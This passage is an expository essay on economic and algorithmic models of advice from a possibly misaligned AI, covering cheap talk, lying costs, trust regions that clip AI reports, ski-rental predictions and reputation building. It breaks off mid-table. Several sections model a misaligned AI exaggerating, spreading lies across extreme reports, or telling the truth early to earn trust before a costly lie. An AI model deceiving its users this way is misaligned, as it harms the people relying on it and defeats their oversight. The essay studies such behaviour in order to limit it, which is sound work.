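Suppose the AI says only "low" or "high", and that it switches from one to the other at a boundary x. After "low" the patient knows that θ is between 0 and x, so she takes the middle dose, x/2. After "high" she takes (1 + x)/2. When θ is exactly x, the AI must be indifferent between the two messages, so the dose it wants must lie midway between the two doses it can get:

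x + b = ½ · [x/2 + (1 + x)/2].

This puts the boundary at x = 1/2 − 2b. For a bias of b = 0.12, the boundary is 0.26, and she takes 0.13 if the AI says "low" and 0.63 if it says "high". If the best dose is 0.20, the AI would like her to take 0.32. Saying "low" leads to a dose 0.19 below that, and saying "high" leads to one 0.31 above it. The AI therefore says "low", which is true because 0.20 is below the boundary.

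The boundary reaches zero when b is 1/4. At that bias or any larger one, the AI would say "high" whatever the facts, so only babbling is possible. Smaller biases allow more messages. The midpoint condition, applied at every boundary, makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it, so N intervals fit only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put language models in the advisor's role in *Truthful AI Advisors* and calculate the largest N for several biases. The table adds the patient's average squared error, and what that error would be if she let the AI set the dose.

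| Bias b | Most messages possible | Boundaries | Her error after the best cheap talk | Her error if the AI sets the dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.013 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.35 | 0.026 | 0.0064 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.035 | 0.0144 |
| 0.25 | 1 | none | 0.083 | 0.0625 |

Messages recommending low doses are more precise because they go against the AI's interest. An AI biased toward higher doses has little reason to recommend a low one unless the best dose is low.

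Crawford and Sobel prove that every equilibrium divides the range into intervals in this way, under much more general assumptions about payoffs. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected some faulty steps in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem stands. Babbling is always one of the equilibria, so a small bias allows informative advice but doesn't guarantee it. Under some further conditions, both sides expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most intervals, and the decision maker does better in that equilibrium when the two sides' preferences are closer.

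### Nobody is fooled, but both sides lose

With a bias of 0.12, a patient who hears "high" takes 0.63, the average best dose for patients who hear it. Across all patients the dose averages 0.5, the same as if the AI had no bias. The slant only makes the advice vaguer, which leaves both the patient and the AI worse off. Her average error is 0.035, and the AI's average loss is 0.050. If the AI could commit to reporting θ exactly, her error would fall to zero and its loss to 0.0144. It can't make that commitment through cheap talk, because she would then believe its figures and it would gain by raising them.

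Seeing through an advisor does not always help. The last column of the table shows that, at every bias listed, the patient does better by letting the AI choose the dose. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) cites a 2002 proof by Wouter Dessein that, in this example, handing over the decision beats listening whenever cheap talk could convey anything. Taking the AI's figures at face value has the same effect, since the AI would then name the dose it wants. Her dose would always be 0.12 too high, but that is a smaller error than she makes with only two vague messages.

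But she has to be able to commit to following the AI's advice. Once the AI has named 0.62, she can tell that the best dose is 0.50 and will want to take that instead. If the AI expects her to do so, it won't name 0.62. So trusting a slightly biased advisor is a sound policy only if she can stick to it and is right about how small the bias is.

### Why language becomes inflated

Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk explains vagueness better than exaggeration, because in the model any words would work equally well as long as the listener knows how the advisor uses them. Yet analysts' recommendations and academic references do tend to be inflated when taken literally. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) explains this inflation by supposing that some readers do take the words literally.

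Suppose a share is worth $100 and an analyst wants investors, on average, to value it at $10 more. A fraction q of them believe whatever the analyst says, while the others know how much analysts inflate and correct for it. If θ is the true value and b the analyst's bias, a claim of m produces an average valuation of (1 − q)θ + qm. The analyst wants this to equal θ + b, and so says

m = θ + b/q.

If a quarter of investors are credulous, the analyst says the share is worth $140. The sceptics subtract $40 and correctly value it at $100, while the credulous investors overvalue it by $40. The average valuation is $110, which is what the analyst wanted. The analyst has no reason to offset the sceptics' discount by claiming $150, because that would push the average too high.

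If the share of credulous investors falls to a tenth, the analyst says $200 and each of them overvalues the stock by $100. The average squared error over all investors is b²/q, which rises from 400 to 1,000. Teaching some investors to be suspicious therefore makes things worse for those who remain trusting. Kartik and colleagues see this as a reason for rules that separate a bank's research from its investment banking, which would protect naive investors and leave sceptical ones unaffected.

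They also consider readers who expect some exaggeration but correct for it by a rule of thumb, and count them as partly naive. The patient who always moves halfway is close to this type. Her estimate still rises with the claim, so the advisor can raise the claim until her estimate reaches the advisor's target.

With a single reader, who is credulous with probability q, the analyst may still say $140, but the result is much worse for the analyst. A sceptical reader ends up $10 below the valuation the analyst wants, and a credulous one $30 above it. Raising the claim would bring a sceptical reader closer to that valuation and push a credulous one further from it, and at q = 1/4 the two effects cancel. This can happen even if the reader is sceptical, as long as the analyst thinks she might be credulous.

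All of these results hold only if the scale has no upper limit. On the patient's scale from 0 to 1, the AI would run out of higher claims to make, so it would send the same message for all the highest doses.

### Putting a price on false claims

In Kartik's model, the scale is still bounded, the reader is fully sceptical, and the advisor incurs a loss for misreporting. The loss might come from audits, the work of faking evidence or a dislike of lying. In the dose example, the AI loses k(m − θ)² when it claims m, where k sets how large the loss is for a given lie.

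For k = 1 and a bias of 0.12, there is an equilibrium in which the AI exaggerates by nearly 0.12 over most of the range. When the best dose is 0.50, the AI claims 0.62, and the patient subtracts 0.12 and takes 0.50. A fixed discount works because the penalty for each extra step of exaggeration is as large as what the AI could gain from it. The discount fails only near the top of the range, where the AI claims 1 for any best dose above about 0.83 and the patient takes 0.92. Her average squared error is about 0.0004, roughly a ninetieth of what it was with cheap talk. The AI also does better, with an average loss of about 0.03 instead of 0.05, even with the penalty for lying included.

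The AI accepts a penalty for telling lies that nobody believes because the person it advises expects inflated claims. If it truthfully claimed 0.50, she would take it to mean about 0.38, so it has to exaggerate to be understood correctly.

Lying costs also keep advice informative at larger biases. Cheap talk conveys nothing once the bias b reaches 1/4, but in the equilibria Kartik studies, advice stays informative until b reaches 1/4 + k. If people dislike lying, this may help explain why they often reveal more in laboratory games than cheap-talk theory predicts.

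Eilat and Neeman (2023), in *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, penalize the advisor for misleading the reader rather than for saying something literally false. In the dose model, raising this penalty has much the same effect as reducing the bias. Their simpler example can be applied to a drug that works for one patient in three. The patient will take it only if she thinks it at least 50% likely to work, and the AI gains 1 if she takes it. Without a penalty, the AI would recommend the drug to everyone, so she ignores the AI and never takes it. Suppose instead that the penalty equals the amount by which the deception shifts her belief. Persuading her that a useless drug is certain to work then carries a penalty of 1, which cancels the gain, so honest advice can be an equilibrium.

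Raising the penalty for deception further can remove this benefit. If the penalty is unlimited, the AI can commit to any practice, including a slanted one. Its best choice is to recommend the drug to every patient it would help and to half of those it wouldn't. A recommendation is then right half the time, which is just enough for her to take the drug. She makes the right choice two times in three, the same as if she had ignored the AI.

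### How an honest advisor can stand apart

In his lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, Sobel (2007) describes two alternatives to cheap talk, costly signals and verifiable information. When information is verifiable, the facts determine which messages the sender can send.

A promised refund is a costly signal that can separate honest advice from dishonest advice. Suppose the developer makes $1,000 whenever a patient buys treatment A, and that A fails 10% of the patients it suits and 70% of the others. If the developer promises to pay $5,000 for every failure, it expects to make $500 by recommending A to a patient it suits and to lose $2,500 by recommending it to anyone else, so only the honest recommendation is worth making. Any payment between about $1,430 and $10,000 has this effect. A flat fee charged to the developer for giving advice would not, because it would deter both kinds of recommendation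 if it were above $1,000 and neither if it were below.

The patient must be able to tell later that the treatment failed, and whoever chooses the message must bear the penalty. If the AI's aims differ from both the patient's and its developer's, it may be willing to make promises that cost the developer money.

Checkable evidence can convey more than bare claims. Suppose the AI always wants the highest dose it can get, so its bare claims would be useless, but it holds test results that prove the best dose. It can withhold them but can't forge them. If it never showed them, she would take 0.5, so it shows them whenever they support a higher dose. Silence then means that the best dose is below 0.5, and she responds by taking 0.25. Now the AI gains by showing any result above 0.25, so silence implies an even lower dose, and this continues until silence can only mean zero. Kartik traces this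 "unraveling argument" to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

The patient's suspicion drives the whole process, and the AI can't exploit it. Kartik extends the argument to vague statements. If the AI says that the best dose is between 0.3 and 0.8, she treats this as a claim of 0.3. An honest AI loses nothing, because it can show her the exact result. But she has to know that the AI has results, or she will suspect an honest AI that has none of hiding them. She must also know which way the AI leans, since one that wanted low doses would withhold results that favor high ones.

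## Rules that limit what a misaligned advisor can do

A patient's response rule works as a menu from which the advisor picks. She wants a menu long enough for an honest advisor to help her but short enough to limit the damage from a dishonest one. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) works out which menu is best.

Their advisor learns something about the state of the world and reports a probability for each possible state. With probability α it is aligned and reports what it believes. Otherwise it may report anything. The decision maker knows α and knows how often an honest advisor would make each report, but she assumes nothing about how a misaligned one behaves. She scores a response rule σ by

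V(σ) = α · (payoff from truthful advice) + (1 − α) · (worst-case payoff),

and chooses the rule with the highest score. The worst-case payoff is what she expects if a misaligned advisor does the most damage it can against that rule. She doesn't have to believe that the AI is hostile. An AI that wants a commission, or one with a fixed habit of lying, can't hurt her more than the worst case does, so the score is a guarantee against them too.

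Dworczak and Smolin prove that every optimal rule is equivalent to one that uses a *trust region*, a set of reports that the decision maker accepts as given. She treats a report outside the region as if it were the closest one inside. For a yes-or-no question, the region is a range of probabilities, and the rule clips reports to that range, as the patient did when she accepted figures between 25% and 75%.

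"Closest" here means least costly. Let U(m) be the payoff she expects if she believes m and acts on it. If m is correct but she acts on m′ instead, she loses

D(m, m′) = U(m) − U(m′) − ∇U(m′) · (m − m′),

where ∇U is the slope of U. Mathematicians call this quantity the Bregman distance. She picks the trusted report with the smallest D, because that costs her least if the advisor was honest.

### Why the best rule never inverts

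The proof begins by removing from the menu reactions that aren't the best response to any belief. For each of these, some other reaction does better in every state of the world, so switching to it helps the decision maker whichever advisor she has. She therefore never gains by misusing what she knows herself.

Because a misaligned advisor can pick any reaction on the menu, the damage it can do depends on which reactions are there, not on which message triggers which. The decision maker can therefore match messages to reactions in whatever way works best when the advisor is honest. Under the trust region rule, a report of 60% triggers the best response to 60% if the menu contains it, and otherwise the substitute with the smallest loss.

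For every α, inverting the advice keeps the same menu of reactions, so the worst case is the same. But it matches the messages to the wrong reactions, which makes an honest advisor less useful or even harmful. As α falls, the best menu shrinks to a single reaction, which means ignoring the advisor, but inverting the advice never becomes best.

### A doctor and an AI that reads x-rays

Dworczak and Smolin's main example is a doctor deciding whether to order more tests for a patient who is equally likely to be sick or healthy. The doctor estimates the chance that the patient is sick from an interview, and an AI estimates it from an x-ray. Each estimate, taken alone, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. The doctor scores 1 if she tests a sick patient or sends a healthy one home, and 0 otherwise.

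When α is above 1/2, the trust region runs from ℓ to 1 − ℓ, where

ℓ = [√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)] / 2α.

For α = 0.75, this gives (√0.625 − 0.25)/1.5, or about 0.36.

| Alignment probability α | Reports the doctor takes at face value |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | None (she keeps to the prior of 50%) |
| 0.6 | 45% to 55% |
| 0.75 | 36% to 64% |
| 0.9 | 24% to 76% |
| 0.99 | 8% to 92% |

Suppose α is 0.75, the interview alone suggests a 30% chance that the patient is sick, and the AI reports 95%. If the doctor trusted the AI completely, she would combine the two figures by Bayes's rule, get 89% and order the tests. Under the optimal rule, she treats the 95% as 64%, gets 43% and doesn't order them. The AI's report can change a close decision but can't outweigh strong evidence from the interview.

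The next table compares this rule with others at the same α. If the AI's honest estimate is m and the doctor acts as if it were m′, her chance of deciding correctly falls by (m − m′)². A misaligned AI does the most damage by reporting the figure on the menu farthest from m.

| Response to the AI | Correct if the AI is aligned | Correct if it does its worst | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
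| Follow | 83.3% | 25.0% | 68.8% |
| Discount halfway towards 50% | 81.3% | 56.3% | 75.0% |
| Clip to 25%–75% | 82.3% | 56.3% | 75.8% |
| Clip to 36%–64% | 80.2% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Clip to 36%–64%, then invert | 66.6% | 66.1% | 66.5% |

Fully trusting the AI does worse than ignoring it, even though it is probably aligned, because a misaligned AI can claim certainty and so overrule everything the doctor knows. Full trust does better than ignoring the AI only when α exceeds 6/7, or about 86%. Clipping the AI's reports to 25%–75% is as safe as discounting them halfway, and gains the doctor about one percentage point more when the AI is honest.

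A fully trustworthy AI would add 8.3 percentage points to the doctor's accuracy, but the best rule guarantees only 1.7 of them, or 4.7 when α = 0.9. She may do better in practice, since few misaligned advisors will do exactly the worst thing, but she can't count on it.

The region moves if one mistake matters more than the other. When testing a sick patient is worth more than sparing a healthy one the test, the doctor should trust high reports slightly more and low reports slightly less. In this example, if testing a sick patient is worth four times as much, the limits at α = 0.75 rise by only about 0.2 percentage points.

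### Why the doctor can publish her rule

The optimal rule doesn't depend on secrecy, because its worst-case payoff is calculated for a misaligned AI that knows the rule. A doctor who clips the AI's advice can therefore disclose her limits without lowering that worst-case payoff. Inverting the advice is safe only while the AI misjudges how she will respond to it.

The decision maker doesn't need to bind herself to the rule either. In Crawford and Sobel's dose example, trusting a slightly biased AI was a good policy that the patient would want to abandon as soon as she heard the AI's figure. Dworczak and Smolin show that clipping doesn't have this problem. They treat the choice of rule as a zero-sum game between the decision maker and the misaligned advisor, and prove a *minimax theorem*: she can guarantee as much by choosing her rule first as she could if the misaligned advisor had to reveal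 its strategy first. It follows that there is an equilibrium in which clipping is the correct way to interpret what she hears. The general proof assumes finitely many possible reports and private signals, but they prove the result for the doctor's case separately.

In that equilibrium, a misaligned AI that thinks the patient is probably sick reports a low figure, and one that thinks the patient is probably healthy reports a high figure. It spreads its lies over the extreme reports in exact proportions. At α = 0.75, about 60% of reports of "10%" come from an aligned AI, and those patients have a 10% chance of being sick. The other 40% come from a misaligned AI, and those patients have a 75% chance on average. A patient with this report is therefore sick with probability

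0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 75% = 36%,

which is the lower limit of the trust region. More extreme reports attract more lies, so a report of "2%" also means 36%. Moderate reports attract none, because a misaligned AI can do more damage elsewhere, and the doctor can believe them fully.

A known slant produces almost the reverse of this pattern. If an AI always favors a slightly higher dose, all its reports are vague. When the AI is either honest or hostile, only reports at the ends of the scale are uninformative, and those in the middle stay precise.

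### All or nothing with two actions

The trust region grows gradually with α only if the decision maker has many ways to react. The doctor has just two actions, but her own evidence gives her a range of policies, such as "test unless the interview strongly suggests that the patient is healthy". Dworczak and Smolin show that somebody with two actions and no evidence of her own should either follow every recommendation or ignore them all.

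Her threshold depends on two totals. Let G be the average gain from taking the second action whenever it is the better one, and L the average loss from taking it whenever it is the worse one. She should follow the advisor if α is greater than

max(L, G) / (L + G).

Suppose an operation lengthens the lives of one patient in five by two years and shortens the lives of the others by one year. Without advice, a patient refuses the operation. If she follows the AI, she gains 0.4 years on average when it is aligned (G) and loses 0.8 years on average when it is misaligned (L). The expected gain and loss balance at the threshold, α = 2/3.

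The threshold is never below 1/2, and it equals 1/2 only when gains and losses match, as with the two equally likely treatments in the earlier examples. If one action is nearly always right for a patient, the threshold approaches 1, because an honest AI can help her only a little, while a dishonest one could hurt her a lot.

### How little alignment can be enough

When there are more possible states and actions, advice from an advisor that is probably misaligned can be worth hearing. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) gives the simplest case. A prize lies behind one of N doors, the player may open one, and only the AI knows where the prize is. The player should follow the AI's advice if the chance that it is friendly is above 1/N.

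Someone who guesses among five doors wins 20% of the time. If α is 0.3, she wins at least 30% of the time by opening the door the AI names, even though the AI is probably lying. A misaligned AI can name any of the four wrong doors, but the most it can do is reduce her chance of winning from 20% to zero.

Dworczak and Smolin ask in general when a misaligned advisor can make an aligned one's advice uninformative. With N doors, the lies must leave every door equally likely to hold the prize after the AI names one. That takes N − 1 lies for each honest answer, so it is possible only if α is at most 1/N. With two doors, one lie per honest answer is enough, and the limit is 1/2.

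They call the highest α at which such jamming works the *minimal viable alignment*. With N states, it lies between 1/N and 1/2, depending on what the advisor knows. If an honest advisor can make K different reports, and none of the beliefs they express is a weighted combination of the others, it is 1/K. It can also stay at 1/2 however many states there are. In one of their examples, this happens because the advisor's possible beliefs are spread evenly in all directions around a central point, so each honest report has an opposite lie that can cancel it.

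An α above these low limits means only that advice can help in some decision, and a person with only two actions still needs an α of at least 1/2. The prize example is also unusually forgiving. Suppose one door hides a prize worth 1, another hides a bomb worth −1, and the rest are empty. A random choice is worth 0 on average. Following the AI is worth α − (1 − α), because a misaligned AI sends the player to the bomb, so she should follow it only if α is above 1/2. The possible loss matters in chess too, where Miller and colleagues argue that a player in a nearly hopeless position should take advice even from an AI that is probably hostile, because she has almost nothing left to lose.

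### Ski rental and untrusted predictions

Computer scientists reached similar rules by asking how *online algorithms*, which must act before all their input arrives, should use predictions that may be wrong. They call an algorithm's performance when the prediction is right its *consistency* and its performance in the worst case its *robustness*. The worst case covers every possible error, including deliberate ones.

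The standard example is a skier who can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $100, and doesn't know how many days she will ski. If she knew, she would pay either $100 or the total rent, whichever was less. Without a forecast, her best fixed plan is to rent for 99 days and buy on day 100, which never costs more than twice that amount.

Now an AI forecasts how long she will ski. She could buy at once if it says at least 100 days and otherwise rent forever. She would then pay the ideal cost if the forecast is correct, but could end up renting for years if it falsely predicts a short season. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, presented by Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina in 2018, offers a compromise with a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust. If the price is b, she buys on day λb after a forecast of at least b days and on day b/λ after a shorter one,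 rounding up. Her cost is at most 1 + λ times the ideal if the forecast is right, and at most 1 + 1/λ times even if it is wrong.

The table gives the exact worst cases for a price of $100, as multiples of the ideal cost.

| Trust parameter λ | Buys after a long forecast | Buys after a short forecast | Worst cost if the forecast is right | Worst cost for any forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind trust | Day 1 | Never | 1.00 | No limit |
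| 0.2 | Day 20 | Day 500 | 1.19 | 5.99 |
| 0.5 | Day 50 | Day 200 | 1.49 | 2.99 |
| 0.8 | Day 80 | Day 125 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| 1 (forecast ignored) | Day 100 | Day 100 | 1.99 | 1.99 |

An adversary that knows λ = 0.5 can only make her buy on day 50 or day 200. If she buys on day 50 and then gives up skiing, she has paid $149 instead of $50. If she waits until day 200, she pays $299 instead of $100. The adversary can't push her cost above three times the ideal, however well it understands her rule.

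Inverting the advice fails here as it did for the doctor. If the skier swapped the two dates, she would still pay at most about three times the ideal, because she would be choosing between the same dates. But a correct forecast of a long season would now make her wait until day 200, so she could pay almost that much even with an honest AI.

Kumar and colleagues also give a version that draws the buying day at random. For λ = 0.5 and a price of $100, its expected cost is at most 1.27 times the ideal if the forecast is right and at most 2.61 times otherwise. The adversary may know the odds, but the guarantee holds only if it doesn't know which day the skier has drawn.

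A skier who has an alignment probability can use it to choose λ. Yoshinaga and Kawase (2026), in *Analyzing the effect of prediction accuracy on the distributionally-robust competitive ratio*, study a score that adds consistency, weighted by the chance that the prediction is right, to robustness, weighted by the chance that it may be wrong. It has the same form as Dworczak and Smolin's V, with costs in place of payoffs. If α is the chance that the forecast is right, the fixed-date rule's score is about

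α(1 + λ) + (1 − α)(1 + 1/λ),

which is lowest at λ = √((1 − α)/α). For α = 0.9, the skier should set λ to 1/3 and can expect to pay at most 1.6 times the ideal. At α = 1/2 or below, the best λ is 1, so she ignores the forecast. Yoshinaga and Kawase call such a cut-off the *critical accuracy*, and show how to compute it when the forecast is a range of days and the skier may randomize.

### Later results on untrusted predictions

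*Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Li, Christianson and Li, 2025) cites a 2020 proof by Wei and Zhang that no rule can improve on the two ski-rental guarantees together. But both guarantees are set by the worst forecast, so a rule can still do better on other forecasts. After a short forecast, for example, the skier gains nothing by waiting beyond day 100 to buy. If she buys on day 100, she still pays the ideal cost when the forecast is right, and the most she can pay after that forecast drops from 5.99 to 1.99 times the ideal at λ = 0.2. Li and colleagues design rules that can't be improved in this way for any forecast. These rules protect her more against honest mistakes than against an adversary, which can still make her pay almost six times the ideal by forecasting a long season.

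In *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice*, Kim and Fan (2026) let the forecast be a full set of probabilities, possibly from a malicious source. The skier works out the best buying day for that forecast. If that day falls before day λb or after day b/λ, she moves it to the nearer limit. Under this rule, which they call the Clamp Policy, her cost never exceeds 1 + 1/λ − 1/b times the ideal.

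Suppose skis cost $90, λ is 1/3, and the AI gives even odds of skiing for 60 or 180 days. The best plan is to rent for 60 days and then buy, which costs $105 on average. Day 61 falls between the limits of day 30 and day 270, so the skier follows the plan exactly. Under the older rule, she would buy around day 30 or day 270, which Kim and Fan say would cost $120.

Another way to limit an advisor is to follow its advice only some of the time, chosen at random. In *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (Dallot, Emek and colleagues, 2026), an algorithm follows each piece of advice with probability τ and otherwise acts as it would without advice. One application is matching each arriving user to an advertiser before the next user appears. Without advice, the best-known method guarantees 63% of the largest possible number of matches. With τ = 1/2, the guarantee rises to 79% if all the advice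 is good and falls to 50% if an adversary writes all of it. The algorithm doesn't judge whether advice looks suspicious, so an adversary gains nothing by making bad advice look plausible.

### How much to tell the AI

A decision maker can also limit a misaligned AI by controlling what information it sees before it gives advice. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers a hospital that asks an AI which patients need a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it scores 1, treating one who doesn't scores -1, and leaving a patient untreated scores 0. The hospital knows from past data how many patients need the treatment, and it rejects any report that contradicts this total. The hospital chooses which patient attributes to show the AI, without knowing how those attributes relate to need.

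In their example, 40% of patients need the treatment, and the hospital gives the AI an attribute that splits patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI says so, which scores 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the groups are the same but the AI falsely reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. The report passes the check because two-thirds of 60% is 40%, which matches the overall share of patients who need treatment. The hospital then treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and scores −0.6 per patient.

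The hospital can reduce the damage by choosing an attribute that picks out fewer patients. If it picks out just under 20% of them, the AI can no longer get the rest treated, because it would have to claim that at least half of the other 80% need treatment, which would exceed the known total. The best case is then about 0.2 and the worst about −0.2. Fudenberg and Liang call this the *hedge point*. Showing the AI nothing scores 0, since the hospital then treats nobody.

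Here α is the probability that the AI is aligned, whereas Fudenberg and Liang use α for the opposite, the weight on the worst case. The three policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Expected score | Best when α is |
|---|---|---|
| Show the 40/60 attribute | α − 0.6 | Above 2/3 |
| Single out just under 20% | 0.4α − 0.2 | Between 1/2 and 2/3 |
| Show nothing | 0 | Below 1/2 |

If fewer than a third or more than two-thirds of patients need treatment, the middle policy loses its advantage and the hospital switches directly from full disclosure to none at α = 1/2. A hospital that has several groups of patients and is losing confidence in the AI should hedge first in the groups where the share of patients who need treatment is furthest from 50%, because hedging gives up the least there.

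The hospital's check against past data gives it part of the protection that clipping gives the doctor. The check limits how many patients a lie can affect, though the AI can still lie about who needs treatment. The economist Alexander Frankel used a similar limit in *Aligned Delegation* (2014), which Dworczak and Smolin name as the closest earlier work on delegation. A school that doesn't know whether a teacher is a harsh or a lenient grader can fix the number of students who get each grade and let the teacher decide who gets which. Harsh and lenient teachers then behave alike, provided that both want better students to have better grades. Quotas don't protect against a hostile teacher, who would give the best grades to the worst students.

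The doctor in *Robust Trust* has no such choice about attributes, because the x-ray determines what the AI knows. She can choose whether to show the AI her interview notes, but Dworczak and Smolin observe that she would never want to. She can combine the two sources herself, and an AI that knew her estimate could tailor its lies to it.

### What the guarantees depend on

The decision maker cannot learn α from any of these rules, but an error in her estimate matters less under clipping than under full trust. A doctor who believes α is 0.9 will accept reports between 24% and 76%, and she does better than she would by ignoring the AI as long as the true α is above about 0.73. If she uses the limits for α = 0.75, this holds as long as the true α is above about 0.63. If she knows only a range for α, she should use the lowest value in it, since the guarantee is always weakest there.

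The doctor must also know how often an honest AI would make each report. The 36%–64% region applies when an honest AI is equally likely to report any figure. If an honest AI always knew the answer and reported 0% or 100%, the region at α = 0.75 would widen to 25%–75%. If the x-ray were so blurred that an honest AI could report only 40% or 60%, the region would shrink to 45%–55%. A doctor who used the 25%–75% limits with that weaker AI would be right only 72.9% of the time in the worst case, which is worse than ignoring the AI. The frequencies of honest reports may be hard to learn for a new AI system, because its record mixes honest reports with any dishonest ones.

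The model also assumes that an aligned AI's probabilities are accurate. An aligned AI that gives a probability of 60% when the true figure is 45% will mislead the doctor inside the trust region, where she does not correct for errors. The survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) describes a similar weakness in rules for untrusted predictions. A rule can have the best possible pair of guarantees, one for perfect predictions and one for arbitrary ones, and still perform badly when a prediction is slightly wrong.

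Both economic models cover a single decision and an AI that is either fully aligned or as harmful as possible. Fudenberg and Liang list repeated use and partial alignment as open questions. With repeated use, an AI can give good advice on minor cases to raise the doctor's α before a major one. Dallot and colleagues model long sequences of advice, but they assume each piece is good or bad independently at random. A misaligned advisor would instead choose when to give bad advice, and the algorithm's only guarantee against it is the one for advice that is always bad.

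Dworczak and Smolin's optimism depends on the human keeping the final say. Clipping limits the effect an AI can have through the doctor's estimate. It doesn't help if the AI can order treatment itself or persuade her to drop the rule. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) finds that handing over all decisions to an AI whose values differ from the user's requires nearly perfect alignment. Handing over particular kinds of decision can be reasonable with moderate misalignment, if the AI is accurate enough or can do enough that the user can't. Dworczak and Smolin suggest a similar division, in which the AI acts freely within an approved range and anything more drastic needs a further test, a second reader or a person's signature.

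## Repeated advice and the advisor's reputation

A patient who consults the same AI many times can check how its advice turned out and revise α after each decision. A misaligned AI then has a reason to tell the truth for a while, because it needs her trust later. But an aligned AI may give worse advice to avoid seeming misaligned.

### A friend or an enemy

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied a decision maker who can judge an advisor's motives only by what the advisor does. The advisor is either a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, whose interests are the opposite of hers. After each decision she learns whether the advice was true, so a single lie proves that the advisor is an enemy. From then on the game is zero-sum, so she ignores the advice.

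The enemy can therefore lie successfully only once and has to decide when. Each true answer helps the person it advises, which the enemy dislikes, but it keeps her listening. So the enemy tells the truth while little is at stake, and lies once it would gain more from lying than it could gain later by keeping its reputation.

Suppose the patient faces two decisions worth 6 points in total. Each is a choice between two treatments that are equally likely to be the better one, and she scores the points only if she picks the better treatment. Her α is 0.7, so she follows the AI until she catches it lying. If a misaligned AI lies about the first decision, she gets nothing from it, then tosses a coin for the second and gets half its points on average. If the AI waits until the second decision to lie, she gets all the points from the first and none from the second. The AI chooses whichever option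 leaves her with fewer points.

| Points at stake (first, second) | Her score if it lies at once | Her score if it waits | What a misaligned AI does | Her expected score at α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1 | 0.5 | 5 | Lies at once | 4.35 |
| 3, 3 | 1.5 | 3 | Lies at once | 4.65 |
| 2, 4 | 2 | 2 | Either | 4.80 |
| 1, 5 | 2.5 | 1 | Waits | 4.50 |

The misaligned AI waits until the second round to lie if the second decision is worth more than twice as much as the first. When the stakes are 1 and 5, both kinds of AI tell the truth in the first round, so a correct answer in that round gives the patient no evidence about which kind she has, and α should stay at 0.7. If she took the answer as a sign of good character, she would trust the AI more just before the round in which a misaligned one would lie.

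Even so, she does better by keeping track of lies than by following the AI both times regardless, which would earn her 4.2 points on average. Repetition can also make a distrusted advisor useful. With α at 0.3 she would ignore advice on a single decision. But if the stakes are 1 and 5, there is an equilibrium in which a misaligned AI tells the truth in the first round three times in seven. The first recommendation is then right with probability

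0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6,

so she should follow it. If it proves correct, her α rises to 0.5. She is then indifferent about the second recommendation, and follows it often enough (40% of the time) to make the early truth worth the AI's while.

If a user catches an AI lying, doing the opposite of what it advises next would be a serious mistake. If the AI expects this, it can lie about a decision worth 1 point, let her catch the lie, and then tell the truth about one worth 5. She would do the opposite and score 0 on both. If she had ignored the AI after the first lie, her expected score on the second decision would have been 2.5 points.

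### Lies that pass for mistakes

Real advisors are sometimes wrong without lying. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's model to advisors with imperfect information, such as company insiders and financial gurus. An error no longer proves dishonesty, so an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out". The opportunist sometimes tells the truth to build its reputation and sometimes lies to profit from it.

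Suppose an honest medical AI is right 90% of the time. A misaligned one has the same information but says the opposite of what it believes in one case out of five. It is then wrong in 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26% of cases. If the patient starts with α at 0.7 and sees an error, Bayes's rule gives

0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.26) = 0.47.

Five correct recommendations in a row bring her back to 0.7.

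Over 100 cases, she would expect 26 errors from this AI and 10 from an honest one, so she would probably notice the difference eventually. If an honest AI were right only 60% of the time, the figures would be 44 and 40, which are hard to tell apart. But each lie would also do less damage, cutting her chance of being right from 60% to 40% rather than from 90% to 10%.

A simple count of errors can mislead her in another way. If the AI lies only in the most serious fifth of cases, it is wrong in 90% of those and 10% of the others. It is then right in 74% of all cases, which looks mediocre but useful. To see the problem, she would have to score the serious cases separately, and she may not have had many of them.

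### Honest advice that looks suspicious

Sobel, like Benabou and Laroque, assumed that a friendly advisor tells the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, asked whether it would. He imagined a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. Racists would oppose the policy too, so if she says what she thinks, the policy maker will consider her more likely to be racist and will discount her advice on other questions. She may therefore recommend affirmative action against her own judgment. Wanting good policy is enough to make her do this, even if she isn't vain or worried about her career, because she can't improve later decisions if the policy maker doesn't believe her.

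The same thing can happen to an aligned AI if patients suspect that it earns a commission on treatment A. Suppose α is 0.8 and the AI's evidence points to the right treatment 75% of the time. An aligned AI reports its evidence honestly, and a misaligned one always recommends A. The patient later learns which treatment was right and updates as follows.

| Recommendation | How it turned out | α afterwards |
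|---|---|---|
| B | Right or wrong | 1.00 |
| A | Right | 0.75 |
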